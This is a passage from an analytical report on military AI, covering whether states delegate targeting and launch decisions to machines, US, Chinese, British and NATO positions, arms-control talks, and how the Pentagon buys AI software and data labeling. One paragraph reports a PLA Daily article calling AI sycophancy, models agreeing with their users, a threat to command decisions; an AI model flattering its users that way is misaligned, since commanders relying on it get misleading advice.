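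Mistakes may also do more damage once both sides have delegated, because their machines react to each other. Scharre compares this to financial markets, where automated trading has contributed to sudden crashes. Regulators can halt trading automatically, but war has no regulator to do the same. In the table, if the loss from delegating rose above 5 when both sides did it, a government would do better to keep people in its decisions even against a rival that had delegated.

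*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that automating nuclear launch could appeal to weaker nuclear states that are losing ground, and cites the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. The harm a mistaken launch would do should make this the clearest case for keeping people in the decision. But a government that expects to lose its missiles within minutes may think waiting for a person is more dangerous than risking a mistake.

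### Guessing what the rival is doing

In the prisoner's dilemma, a government delegates regardless of what it believes about its rival, while in the trust dilemma, a wrong belief about the rival can be enough to start the race. Scharre's example is poison gas in the First World War. Germany developed it partly because it feared French work on gas, and both sides suffered more without either gaining a great advantage.

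Something similar may be happening between the United States and China. Americans cite Chinese progress as a reason to hurry. Liu's *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military* reports that a 2026 commentary in PLA Daily, the Chinese military's newspaper, cited the American and Israeli campaign against Iran as a reason for China to speed up. The commentary described AI as part of every stage of the campaign, from intelligence to assessment. As with the Pentagon's 13,000 targets, outsiders can't easily tell how much of that work AI did, so China may be responding partly to American publicity.

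Scharre denied in 2021 that an AI arms race existed, because the Pentagon was spending only about $5 billion a year on AI research, or 0.7 percent of its budget. That argument is out of date, since the 2027 request for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group alone is more than ten times as large, though Congress may never provide most of it. His warning that talk of a race can lead armed forces to skip tests, and so to field weapons that fail, holds up better. But armed forces can skip tests even without a rival. In his main example, the V-22 aircraft, developers ran 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition before a crash that killed 19 people, and the program manager blamed a funding deadline.

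### What China's forces are buying

The best public evidence on Chinese purchases is a set of more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2023 and 2024. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, found requests for software to predict political unrest from news and social media, to detect submarines, and to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Most of the targeting requests concerned finding, fixing and tracking targets, and a few concerned damage assessment.

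On this evidence, China wants to automate much the same steps as the United States. But the study largely excluded robots and autonomous vehicles, so it can't show how much the PLA wants weapons that attack by themselves. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China’s army wants to weaponize AI*, which summarizes a related article by the same researchers, mentions drone swarms, unmanned combat vehicles and autonomous decision-making systems. The analyst Larry Wortzel also sees an aggressive push toward AI-enabled kill chains in PLA writings on lower-level operations, according to The Washington Times (2025).

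These documents are requests, so they don't show what the PLA put into service. Many have small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests that they are for experiments. The PLA seems to be publishing them to attract companies that are new to defense. But state-owned companies and research institutions with long-standing ties to the PLA still lead among the 1,560 organizations that won its AI contracts in those years, according to CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*.

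### What Chinese officers may say, and what the party wants

PLA Daily has insisted for years that commanders make the final decision. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, searched more than 145,000 of its articles for phrases to that effect and found them in 45 articles from 2018 and 153 from 2025. The usual reason given is that only a person can bear responsibility for war. The number of articles mentioning AI also rose, from 967 to 2,513, so the increase is less striking than it looks. Officials approve everything the newspaper prints, so the count shows the authorized position rather than what officers privately believe.

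In June 2026, a PLA Daily article called AI sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users, a "severe threat" to command decisions, according to the South China Morning Post. This concern is reasonable in an army where contradicting a superior is dangerous, because subordinates may already tell commanders what they want to hear.

Party control creates reasons both for and against delegating to AI. Under the principle that "the Party commands the gun", authority over the armed forces belongs to the Central Military Commission, which Xi Jinping chairs. A machine that could start a campaign by itself would threaten the party's authority. Chinese researchers have built an "AI commander" with supreme authority in virtual war games, but they confine it to the laboratory (South China Morning Post, *Chinese scientists create and cage world’s first AI commander*).

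The Chinese Communist Party could prefer machines that carry out its orders exactly to officers who might not. Nouwens's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* discusses AI-enabled command as a way to overcome potential disloyalty. *The PLA and Mission Command* contrasts the PLA's strict orders from above with the American practice of letting junior officers decide how to achieve an aim, and predicts that Chinese troops will depend more on automated decisions. Such automation may move decisions from captains to headquarters, and it could happen even if China had no foreign rival.

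Xi's purges have probably made delegating to AI more tempting for China. Five of the six people he appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022 are gone. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA may want decision-support software partly because its leaders distrust their officers' judgment. Lim objects that officers who have seen their superiors purged will exaggerate their units' readiness, and that the software will then learn from their reports. False readiness reports would do much more harm to a program that uses them to plan a campaign than to one that finds ships in satellite images. So the PLA could become good at targeting while its strategic software gave Xi bad advice with high confidence.

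### Britain and NATO

In late May 2026 Al Carns, the British armed forces minister, told the Financial Times that there must be a human in the loop, but that Britain must be able to remove the human when required, because "our adversaries won’t care about having a human in the loop". In a prisoner's dilemma, Britain would gain by delegating even if its adversaries did care, so he would not need that reason. His argument fits a trust dilemma, in which delegating is the better choice only if adversaries delegate too, so it depends on whether he is right about them. He has good evidence for Russia, which has fielded drones that nobody can call back. China's official writing suggests that it does care about having a human in the loop, though outsiders cannot check what it does in practice.

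Since 2022, British policy has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that select and attack targets. In 2024, Britain told the United Nations that it had no fully autonomous weapons, which it defined as weapons without such involvement, and that it did not intend to develop them. Carns said his view was consistent with this, and that some British missiles already fly ahead and identify their own targets. He may be right that his view is consistent, because "context-appropriate" is about as flexible as the American "appropriate".

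The British government's Defence Investment Plan followed on June 30. *The UK's Drones Won't Always Ask Permission to Fire* (MiGFlug, 2026), a post on an aviation blog, reports that at least some future weapons will make targeting decisions without a person authorizing each strike, though a commander could still choose the area and the kind of target. Britain has since changed governments, and *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) reports that the new one has "doubled down" on the country's ambitions for AI.

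Carns's approach is to keep a person in the loop but preserve the ability to do without one. The British Army's Asgard targeting system already has a human in the loop but could technically run without one, according to a press report cited in *UK crossing the line as it implements use of AI* by Drone Wars, a group that campaigns against armed drones. One risk of this approach is that a rival can't see whether a person is in the loop and may assume there isn't one.

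NATO has gone less far. It completed its purchase of a version of Maven on March 25, 2025, for the command that runs its operations, according to NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025). The purchase took six months, making it one of the fastest in the alliance's history. OODA Loop's *NATO acquires AI military system from Palantir* links this speed to military AI in countries such as China, but also describes European fears that the United States might withdraw its protection. In March 2026, a NATO admiral told Janes that the alliance was installing Maven in all its operational headquarters. Competition has sped up NATO's purchase of software that prepares decisions, but people still approve the strikes.

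### What states have agreed

The broadest talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. At its review conference in November 2026, about 100 countries wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Their opposition blocked it under the consensus rule. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the parties instead agreed to spend two years developing an "instrument" and to recommend whether it should be binding. A month earlier, 163 states had called for negotiations in a vote at the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto.

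China says it supports a binding treaty when conditions are ripe. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), China would ban only weapons that are at once lethal, fully autonomous, impossible to stop, indiscriminate, and able to evolve beyond their makers' control. An off switch would therefore exempt almost any weapon. Even a Russian V2U without a modem might be exempt, because it looks for particular kinds of target and nothing suggests that it rewrites its own program.

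Agreement on nonbinding promises has also weakened. When RSIS (2026) counted, 40 states had endorsed the text from a February 2026 summit on responsible military AI, down from more than 60 at the previous summit. Neither the United States nor China signed. Waldersee (2026) reports in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* that some governments hesitated because of tensions between the United States and its European allies.

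On November 19, Donald Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterward that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this. The Chinese state news agency gave a vaguer account, in which Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained what counts as major or how anyone would check compliance.

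### Does a promise change the game?

In the prisoner's dilemma, a promise like this has almost no effect, because a government that breaks it while its rival keeps it gains 3. If inspectors had a 10 percent chance of catching a violation, the penalty would have to exceed 30 to deter it. Inspectors can count missiles, but whether a program waits for approval may depend on a setting that an operator can change in a minute.

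In the trust dilemma, even a weak promise can help, because each side wants to keep people involved in its decisions if the other will. With the numbers used earlier, a government should keep them involved if it is more than 75 percent sure its rival will too. A promise that raised its confidence from 60 to 80 percent would change its choice. An unwritten understanding with undefined terms probably won't raise it that much. Regular talks between the two armed forces about who approves what, or inviting observers to an exercise, might do more.

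The White House announced in September that the United States and China had also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. This could help even if both sides delegate, because a president who learns within minutes that a drone attacked by mistake may decide not to retaliate. According to InfoCom, a Greek technology site, the announcement gave no opening date, and it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to disclose.

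## How do militaries buy AI, and does the lowest bidder win?

Fear of losing a race to China has also changed how the Pentagon buys. In November 2025 it began an overhaul meant to put its whole buying system "on a wartime footing" and to "accept more risk", according to *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub 2026), a study for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York. The lowest bidder usually does not win contracts for software that picks targets or helps plan campaigns, despite an old joke among American soldiers that the lowest bidder made their equipment. Price probably matters more for support work, subcontracts and expendable drones, and AI companies have offered chatbots to federal agencies for almost nothing.

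### Six routes to a contract

Suppose the Army wants software that finds trucks in drone video, and requires it to find at least 80 percent of them. Company A offers software that finds 81 percent for $4 million, company B offers 95 percent for $5 million, and company C offers 75 percent for $3 million. In this invented example, which company wins depends on the procurement method the Army chooses.

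| Route | Who competes | What decides | Likely winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest price technically acceptable (LPTA) | Companies that meet the minimum | Price | A |
| Best-value tradeoff | Companies that answer the solicitation | Price weighed against quality | A or B |
| Highest technically rated | Companies that answer the solicitation | Quality, if the price is fair | B |
| Sole-source award | Nobody | Negotiation with one company | Whichever company the Army approached |
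| Commercial purchase | Several sellers or only one | The product, with the public market as a check on price | Any company that already sells such software |
| Other transaction agreement | Companies that pitch a prototype | The pitch, then the prototype | Probably B |

Under the *FAR Overhaul*, a rewrite of the main federal buying rules that began in 2025, officials are to evaluate both price and quality in nearly every competition. They can still choose the cheapest acceptable offer. The Army, for example, may decide that a system that finds 14 more trucks in every hundred isn't worth an extra $1 million.

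Classing a purchase as "commercial" mainly reduces what the seller has to disclose. Under a 1962 law, a company without real competition normally has to certify its cost data for a large contract. Sellers of commercial products are exempt, on the theory that other customers keep their prices fair. But since the 1990s the exemption has covered products that are merely "of a type" the public uses, including some developed mainly for the military. Toh and Ayoub report that Honeywell doubled the price of the Chinook helicopter's engine after the Pentagon classed it as commercial.

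An other transaction agreement often starts with a "commercial solutions opening". The Pentagon describes a problem, and companies respond with short papers, slides and video demonstrations. Officials judge these without a formal set of criteria and can pick several. The 2016 defense act lets them move a successful prototype into production without another competition, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex*. So a company could win with an impressive demonstration, then negotiate the price of 10,000 licenses without competing bids.

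Hegseth has made these two methods the default for buying software. The Pentagon signed about 1,700 other transaction agreements in 2019 and 7,400 in 2024. The 2024 agreements were worth $18 billion, but only about $2.2 billion of that was for production following a prototype. Although Congress created the agreements to attract newcomers, most of the money has gone to the big traditional contractors. Frank Kendall, who ran Pentagon buying under President Obama and encouraged some use of the agreements, told the Bulletin that they are also a perfect way to arrange sweetheart deals. The Pentagon's inspector general found in 2021 and 2022 that the Pentagon didn't know how many of these agreements it had.

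### What Congress did about the cheapest offer

Congress restricted lowest price technically acceptable (LPTA) contracting in December 2016, in the defense act for fiscal 2017, and added to the restrictions a year later. The Department of Defense implemented them in a 2019 rule in its *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement*. The current version, the department's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 15* (2026), took effect on March 16 and sets eight conditions for using LPTA.

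The official in charge must be able to state the minimum requirements clearly, expect little or no extra value from a product that exceeds them, and need almost no subjective judgment to compare offers. She must be confident that reading every technical proposal wouldn't reveal a useful extra, and that another method wouldn't bring in more innovation. The goods must be expendable, nontechnical or short-lived. The lowest price must reflect the product's cost over its whole life, and she must record her reasons in the contract file.

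The truck-finding software fails several of these conditions. Finding 95 percent of trucks instead of 81 percent is plainly worth something, and the price of the first version is a poor predictor of the cost of retraining the software for snow.

Officials still seem able to buy expert support services from the cheapest acceptable bidder if they write a good enough justification. Read literally, the condition about goods would stop them from buying any service by LPTA. But the same rules require officials to avoid LPTA "to the maximum extent practicable" for information technology, cybersecurity and other expert services, and that requirement would be pointless if they could never use LPTA for services.

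The rules ban LPTA outright for protective gear and aviation parts whose failure could cause combat casualties, and for the engineering and manufacturing development of major weapon programs. They don't mention AI, so software that produces target lists has no ban of its own, even though a faulty list can also get people killed.

President Trump ordered officials to rewrite the federal procurement rules, keeping only what the law requires or sound buying needs. The LPTA limits are in law, so they stayed, both for the Pentagon and, in the similar form that DoD, GSA and NASA's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2021) introduced, for civilian agencies. Congress also seems to have kept them. The fiscal 2026 defense act amended or repealed 86 provisions of earlier defense acts, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025), but the Pentagon's March rules still cite the 2016 limits as law.

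That act also changed how the Pentagon buys from a catalog run by the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for federal agencies. The catalog lists contracts with prices the GSA has already negotiated. Taft's *FY26 NDAA* explains that the Pentagon must now look for the "best value" in the catalog instead of the "lowest overall cost alternative".

The rewrite isn't final. By late June, officials had issued four of the twelve proposed rules that would make it permanent (*FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul*, 2026). The House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027 Chairman's Mark*, a draft of the next defense act, would write the LPTA limits into the US Code, where another repeal of old defense acts would be less likely to remove them. Congress had not finished that act by early December.

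### What Palantir's contracts show

In 2024 the Pentagon gave Palantir a contract for Maven worth up to $480 million, and in May 2025 it raised the ceiling to $1.3 billion, Newsmax reports. Feinberg's 2026 order to make Maven a program of record also promised stable funding.

Palantir already held the contract when it grew, so the extra $820 million could go only to Palantir, and no rival could offer to do the same work for less. This is better evidence that Palantir was expensive than the contract's high ceiling, because a lowest bidder can also win a large contract.

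The Pentagon has also treated Maven licenses as a commercial purchase. Toh and Ayoub accept that the software resembles what Palantir sells to companies for managing supply chains, but they argue that special features, such as handling classified information, make the commercial price a poor guide. If they are right, the government may be paying too much, which is the opposite of the danger in the soldiers' joke. It has also given up some of the data it would need to check.

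In 2025 the Army combined all 75 of its Palantir contracts into one agreement worth up to $10 billion over ten years. That ceiling averages $1 billion a year, slightly more than the $903 million Palantir earned from the entire Pentagon in fiscal 2025. The agreement includes licenses for Maven, so adding the $10 billion to the $1.3 billion for Maven may count some purchases twice.

Actual spending can also fall far short of a contract's ceiling. Microsoft's agreement to build augmented reality headsets for the Army was worth up to $22 billion, but the program had cost about $1.5 billion by 2023. That year, a congressman revealed that most of the soldiers who used it had reported at least one physical impairment from the headset. Anduril took over as lead contractor in 2025.

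Low price doesn't seem to have decided who supplies the Pentagon's language models either. The four companies that won prototype agreements in July 2025 all got the same maximum value, which would be odd if the Pentagon had been looking for the cheapest.

### How many firms share the money?

*Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026), a study for the Brookings Institution, examined 1,743 federal contracts that took effect between September 2023 and March 2026 and mention AI in their descriptions. The Pentagon had 1,319 of them, worth up to $90.7 billion of the $91.8 billion potential total, or about 99 percent. But all agencies together had committed only $7.2 billion, or 8 percent of that total.

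Eighty-seven percent of the firms had only one or two contracts. Denford and colleagues call this a sign of a healthy market, though they also find that large, established vendors dominate the contract value. Small firms can be most of the winners and still get little of the money. For example, if 87 small firms each have $1 million in contracts and 13 large ones share $1 billion, the small firms get 8 percent of the total.

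Open competition was the most common way to award these contracts, but agencies awarded a significant number without any. Denford and colleagues suggest that this was because officials believed only one firm could do the work. That may often be right, but a firm can become the only one able to do the work by winning the previous contract.

The count is incomplete because a search for "artificial intelligence" will miss contracts for products described as data analytics, and because public reporting on other transaction agreements is limited. Toh and Ayoub avoid the first problem by looking at companies' total defense revenue. Between 2016 and 2025, Anduril's defense revenue grew by 143 percent in a typical year, the fastest of the hundred largest contractors, and Palantir's grew by 54 percent. But in 2025 each company's defense revenue was little more than 1 percent of Lockheed Martin's $76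 billion.

Some of the smaller winners also depend on the larger ones. Saildrone, which makes uncrewed boats, and Shield AI, which makes software that pilots drones, rely on Palantir for key components. Anthropic has supplied its model to the military through Palantir's and Amazon's systems. A military with a hundred suppliers may therefore have far fewer that could continue without Palantir.

### Where low price has more influence

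Lowest price technically acceptable (LPTA) contracting makes the most sense when a buyer can specify exactly what they need, such as a help desk that answers calls within two minutes. Neither the Brookings study nor the Brennan Center's separates LPTA from other competitive awards, so it is unclear how often the Pentagon uses it for AI support.

Data labeling, in which people mark the trucks in thousands of images so that software can learn to find them, is an obvious candidate for lowest-price buying because it can look like clerical work. The Army has spent more than $100 million on labeling by Scale AI since 2021. In 2025 the NGA, the satellite-imagery agency, chose a rival, Enabled Intelligence, for a project worth up to $700 million. Nothing public shows that price decided either award.

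Low price probably matters more in subcontracts. Congress's limits on how the government picks a contractor don't cover how that contractor picks its suppliers. A growing number of AI contracts also have a fixed price, which lets the contractor keep what it saves. Suppose company B wins the truck software for $5 million and has budgeted $1 million for labeling. A labeler who will do the job for $400,000 adds $600,000 to B's profit. B might then choose that labeler for its price, even though the Army chose B for quality and the labels affect how well the software works.

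Mass-produced drones come closer than most AI products to meeting the eight conditions, because they are expendable. The Replicator program, for example, aimed to build thousands of cheap, disposable drones and other weapons. But price per drone is a bad measure if some drones hit more often. In the earlier example from Ukraine, a guidance module that doubled a drone's hit rate cut the cost of each hit by more than 40 percent. An official who knew this could hardly certify that better performance had no value, though she might be able to do so for the drones' batteries.

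### Advanced AI for a dollar

Some of the most advanced AI has had the lowest prices. In 2025 the GSA arranged introductory deals for ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude through its OneGov program. Prices ran from $0.47 to $1 per agency, according to FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals*. However, Will (2026), in *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*, lists Claude's price as $1 per user.

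By May 2026, agencies had placed more than 120 orders under OneGov's AI deals, making the tools available to about 3.4 million people. The federal government has far fewer civilian employees than that, so the total probably includes military staff or counts some people more than once.

No company won these deals by underbidding the others, since an agency could take all three. The suppliers presumably hoped customers would pay more later. Technology officials praised the program, but FedScoop's *GSA's OneGov strategy won quick raves from federal IT leaders* describes a debate over whether its early appeal would last.

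In August 2026 a GSA official said that prices would "eventually increase", and they did within weeks. OpenAI's $1 deal ended on September 30. Agencies now pay half the normal rate for what they use, with no access fee or minimum, until the end of 2028, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*. Anthropic extended its introductory offer by a month, then replaced it with a 40 percent discount, also with no minimum purchase (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*).

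These are still large discounts, but an agency's bill can rise sharply. Suppose an agency has 10,000 employees who each use $20 worth of AI a month at normal rates. The agency paid $1 for the year under the introductory offer, and would pay $1.2 million a year at half the normal rate.

The GSA says its AI deals have saved $1.4 billion, a figure it presumably reached by comparing the deals with normal prices. If so, the figure overstates the savings, because an agency that would never have bought a chatbot for all its staff at the normal price has not saved the difference.

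### Paying for what works

A buyer can learn little from a low price or a good pitch about how a drone will perform under jamming. Ukraine bases part of its purchasing on combat results. Drone units upload video of their strikes, and officials check the footage and award points that depend on the target. The units then spend the points on drones and other equipment in Brave1, a state-backed online market.

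Suppose, again with invented numbers, that destroying a truck earns 20 points. One drone costs 2 points and hits a truck one time in ten, so a unit spends an average of 20 points per truck and breaks even. A second drone costs 3 points and hits one time in four, so the unit spends 12 points per truck and gains 8. The pilots will buy the more expensive drone. They are making the same tradeoff as an American contracting office, but they have flown both drones and can switch with their next order.

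Under the points system, a unit earns nothing when its drone breaks off an attack because a bus has pulled up beside the truck, unless officials find a way to reward restraint. A unit on a quiet part of the front earns less than a busy one, however good its drones are. The points also influence what pilots attack, so if officials double the reward for trucks, more pilots will look for trucks.

Project Agincourt, the team preparing the Pentagon's Autonomous Warfare Command, also plans to fund systems that have worked. "Competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale, and which are cut," Owen West and Max Strasiser wrote in an October 19, 2026 letter, which MeriTalk reported. Robotics companies would work directly with military units. Each regional command could choose its own mix of systems, since a drone that suits Europe may lack the range for the Pacific.

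Hegseth wants to move buying decisions and money closer to frontline units, but his plan so far doesn't let a unit earn its own budget. The House committee's draft defense act would support the general approach by letting officials treat demonstrated performance and speed of delivery as main factors when they set the financial structure of a prototype award.

The biggest difference from Ukraine is the amount of evidence from combat, since Ukrainian pilots learn every day which drones get through. The American strikes on Iran lasted 39 days, so Agincourt will probably have to rely mostly on exercises. The letter doesn't say when operational testing will begin. Someone will also have to decide how heavily to jam the drones in those exercises and whether to include civilian vehicles such as buses. If the judges count only hits, a company that spends money teaching its drone to recognize a bus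 may lose to one that doesn't.

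## Why can a low price buy an untrustworthy system?

A drone maker that trains its software to recognize buses has to charge for the work. A buyer who never tests the drone near a bus can't tell whether the work was done, so a rival can skip it and bid less. Economists call this a problem of hidden quality, and it is common in military AI.

A careful company that makes software to find trucks in drone video pays a second person to relabel each training image. It tests the software on rare cases, such as ambulances and trucks under snow, and checks that nobody has tampered with the training data. It also retrains the software when the enemy repaints its trucks. A buyer who watches a demonstration on a clear day doesn't see any of this work.

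### A bid of 11 that costs 21

Suppose two companies compete to supply this software, and each spends $10 million building it. The careful company spends another $4 million on checking and bids $15 million. The careless company skips the checking and bids $11 million, so either would make a profit of $1 million. A serious failure would cost $100 million. The chance of one is 2 percent with the careful company's software and 10 percent with the careless company's.

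The careful company's software has an expected total cost of $17 million (15 plus 2 percent of 100), compared with $21 million for the careless company's. But if both meet the minimum requirements, an official using LPTA has to pick the careless company. She saves $4 million on the contract and adds $8 million in expected losses from failure.

The careless company's software is the better buy if a failure would cost less than $50 million, as is probably true for a chatbot that drafts memos. It can also look like the better buy if an official leaves out part of the cost of a failure. If she counts $30 million of lost equipment but not the foreign civilians a failure would kill, she gets totals of $14 million for the careless company and $15.6 million for the careful one.

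Paying more for quality doesn't help if she can't see it. The careless company can promise thorough checking, bid $14.9 million and win. The expected total is then $24.9 million, which is more than if she had bought the same software at its original low price.

The contract could instead penalize a company for skipping the checks. Skipping them saves $4 million whether or not the company is caught, so if inspectors catch skipped work one time in five, the penalty must exceed $20 million to deter it. That is more than either company's bid, and a small company might go bankrupt before paying it. If inspectors caught skipped work half the time, a penalty just over $8 million would be enough.

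### Two theories of hidden quality

In *Optimal Procurement Mechanisms*, Manelli and Vincent (1995) analyzed purchases in which sellers know the quality of their goods and the buyer doesn't. If good work costs more, the seller who can bid lowest tends to have the worst product. Their 1992 working paper of the same title says that the usual methods typically deliver the lowest-quality object in this situation. They found that a buyer can often do better by making suppliers take-it-or-leave-it offers in a set order until one accepts.

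In the example, the official can do better by giving up competition. Suppose three in four companies are careful and she can't tell which. If she offers $15 million to the first company on her list, her expected total is $19 million, because she has a three-in-four chance of a careful company, with a total of $17 million, and a one-in-four chance of a careless one, with a total of $25 million. An auction costs her $21 million if even one careless company enters. But if only half the companies are careful, her offer does no better than that auction, and if fewer are, it does worse. In theory, then, auctions aren't always the worse choice. Price competition does harm roughly where an extra dollar of the supplier's costs adds more than a dollar of value, as the $4 million of checking does here.

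Zhang (2025), in *Optimal Procurement Design*, gives the example of custom software, whose buyer may not learn how stable it is until long after signing. He proposes an auction that forbids bids in the price ranges where worries about quality are worst. A company that wanted to bid in a forbidden range has to bid the next permitted price above it, and the buyer settles ties by drawing lots. If the official in the example barred bids below $15 million, the careless company could no longer win just by underbidding. But it could still win the draw, and she would then pay $4 million more for the same bad software.

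*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) shows how quality can suffer even with only one bidder. The contract is too vague to cover everything, so the contractor can make some cuts that lower quality without breaching the contract. Suppose *e* dollars' worth of effort at cutting costs saves *c*(*e*) and lowers the value of the service by *b*(*e*). Counting everyone's interests, the contractor should stop when another dollar of effort adds only a dollar to *c*(*e*) − *b*(*e*). But the contractor keeps the savings while the government bears the loss of quality, so the contractor continues until another dollar adds only a dollar to *c*(*e*). The contractor also puts too little effort into improving quality, because it has to bargain with the government over payment for improvements and gets only half the gain.

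Hart and colleagues assume that each cut saves at least as much value as it destroys. The careless company's cut doesn't fit this assumption, since it saves $4 million but causes $8 million in expected harm.

Hart and colleagues thought private companies should make weapons, because a government can write performance requirements into the contract and companies have stronger reasons to innovate. A missile's range, for example, is easy to specify. They were more worried about private maximum-security prisons, partly because it is hard to specify in a contract when a guard may use force. Targeting software is more like the prison than the missile, because a contract can require it to find 80 percent of trucks, but nobody can list everything it might mistake for a truck.

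### What happened in Turin and at the Pentagon

The best evidence on price-only buying comes from Italian public works, mostly road building and repair. Decarolis (2014) studied these contracts in *Awarding Price, Contract Performance, and Bids Screening*. Italian authorities had to award most of them by a formula that automatically threw out the lowest bids. In 2003, after a collusion scandal, the city of Turin began taking the lowest bid it considered reliable, and the surrounding county soon did the same. Decarolis compared the city and county with similar authorities that kept the formula.

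According to Decarolis's 2013 draft, the winning discount in the city grew by about 13 percent of the maximum price the city would pay, but cost overruns grew by about 6 percent of that maximum and delays grew by 28 percent of the planned time. Decarolis concludes that renegotiation used up at least half of the savings. The city apparently still saved money, though the study had no direct measure of road quality.

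In the county, the discount grew by only 8 percent, and the increases in overruns and delays were about a third as large as the city's and too small to distinguish from chance. The time between opening the bids and awarding the contract grew by 35 to 59 days in the county, against 24 to 34 in the city. Decarolis takes this as a sign that the county's engineers scrutinized suspiciously low bids more closely. The county also had less money to cover overruns, which may have made it stricter. Such scrutiny would be harder for AI contracts, because few contracting officials know what it costs to label a satellite image well, while road engineers know roughly what asphalt costs.

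In *Competition under Incomplete Contracts and the Design of Procurement Policies*, Carril, Gonzalez-Lira and Walker (2026) studied about 86,000 Pentagon contracts, each worth between $10,000 and $40,000. Nearly all went to the lowest acceptable quote. Officials had to advertise a contract online if they expected it to cost more than $25,000, so the researchers could compare purchases above and below that threshold.

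Advertising brought in about 60 percent more bids and lowered prices by 6 percent. Among companies with enough contracts to compare, advertising also raised the share of contracts with cost overruns by 7.6 percentage points, from a base of roughly one in ten. The share with delays rose by 5.0 points, though that estimate is less certain.

When the researchers compared each company only with itself, the increase in overruns shrank to 2.2 points and the increase in delays disappeared. So competition led to worse results mostly because different, worse-performing companies won, not because companies did worse work than before. This fits Manelli and Vincent's theory better than Hart's.

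The extra overruns and delays came mainly from the most complex quarter of purchases, which included medical services and facility operations. For simpler purchases, such as fuel and lumber, Carril and colleagues found no clear harm. They estimate that the Pentagon would save $104 million a year by advertising nearly all simple purchases and few complex ones.

The Pentagon contracts in the study were very different from a contract for targeting software. They were meant to last 54 days on average, and none were for research and development. The study measured money and time, so it can't show that cheaper bidders deliver less accurate or less safe products. But it found problems with complex purchases, and targeting software is far more complex than lumber.

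### Bidding low and charging later

A company can also bid less than a job costs because it expects to raise the price later. Italian rules allowed overruns only in a few exceptional cases, but Decarolis explains that once a city has awarded a contract, it may give in to the contractor's demands for more money to avoid being left with an unfinished road.

Software can put a buyer in the same position through lock-in, where the buyer depends on a supplier because switching has become too expensive. Suppose a company bids $8 million for software that will cost it $10 million to build and another $5 million to maintain for five years. Once the analysts know the software well, moving to a rival would cost $12 million in training, new labels and a new authority to operate, plus $5 million for the rival's upkeep. The company can therefore charge up to $17 million for upkeep before the buyer would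 gain by leaving. If it charges $15 million, the buyer pays $23 million in all. A careful company that bid $15 million and promised upkeep at cost would have charged $20 million.

The careful company could exploit the buyer in the same way if its contract didn't fix the price of upkeep. Officials can reduce this risk by making companies bid on upkeep from the start, and by keeping ownership of the labels so that a rival can train a system on them.

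Hart and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a government has outsourced its foreign policy and has to pay the contractor every time it changes its mind. An army that buys targeting software has a milder version of this problem, because it may have to pay for more work when a new front opens or the enemy fields a new vehicle.

It is hard to prove that a company underbid on purpose. The one-dollar chatbots that became more expensive in 2026 are consistent with this, but agencies could take several of them at once, which makes switching easier. *Pentagon awards $500M contract to Meta-backed Scale AI* (Gokmen, 2026) reports that Scale AI's agreement with the Pentagon's AI office grew from $100 million in September 2025 to $500 million in May 2026. The head of the company's public sector business said the Pentagon had been "pushing the limits" of the first agreement. The Pentagon could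 be spending more because it is satisfied or because it is trapped, and only the price per task, which isn't public, could help show which.

The rules give companies a motive to underbid. A successful prototype can go into production without another competition, so a company might accept a loss on the prototype to get the larger production order.

### Labels for Maven

Data labeling shows how hard it is to judge quality, even for a buyer that tries. In 2025, Enabled Intelligence won the NGA's Sequoia contract, which was the agency's largest labeling effort when it asked for bids a year earlier. The agency planned to rely on a single company for up to seven years (NGA, 2024). Washington Technology's *Enabled Intelligence books $708M data labeling contract* (2025) reports that the winner was only five years old.

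The labels will train software to find targets of interest in satellite and aerial images (Breaking Defense's *Startup Enabled Intelligence nabs NGA’s $708 million AI training contract*). GovConWire's *NGA Selects Enabled Intelligence to Provide AI/ML Data Labeling Service* reports that some of the work is for the agency's part of Maven. A labeler's mistake could therefore lead the software to draw a box around the wrong vehicle on an officer's screen.

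Enabled Intelligence states an accuracy standard of 95 percent, according to Edwards (2026) in *Enabled Intelligence, Seekr Expand AI Data Labeling for NGA*. That standard is useful, but an average can hide errors on rare objects. Suppose that out of every hundred vehicles, 99 are trucks and one is an ambulance. A labeler who marks every vehicle as a truck meets the standard with 99 percent accuracy, yet software trained on those labels will learn to classify ambulances as trucks. The agency could set a separate standard for ambulances, but only if someone anticipates the need for one.

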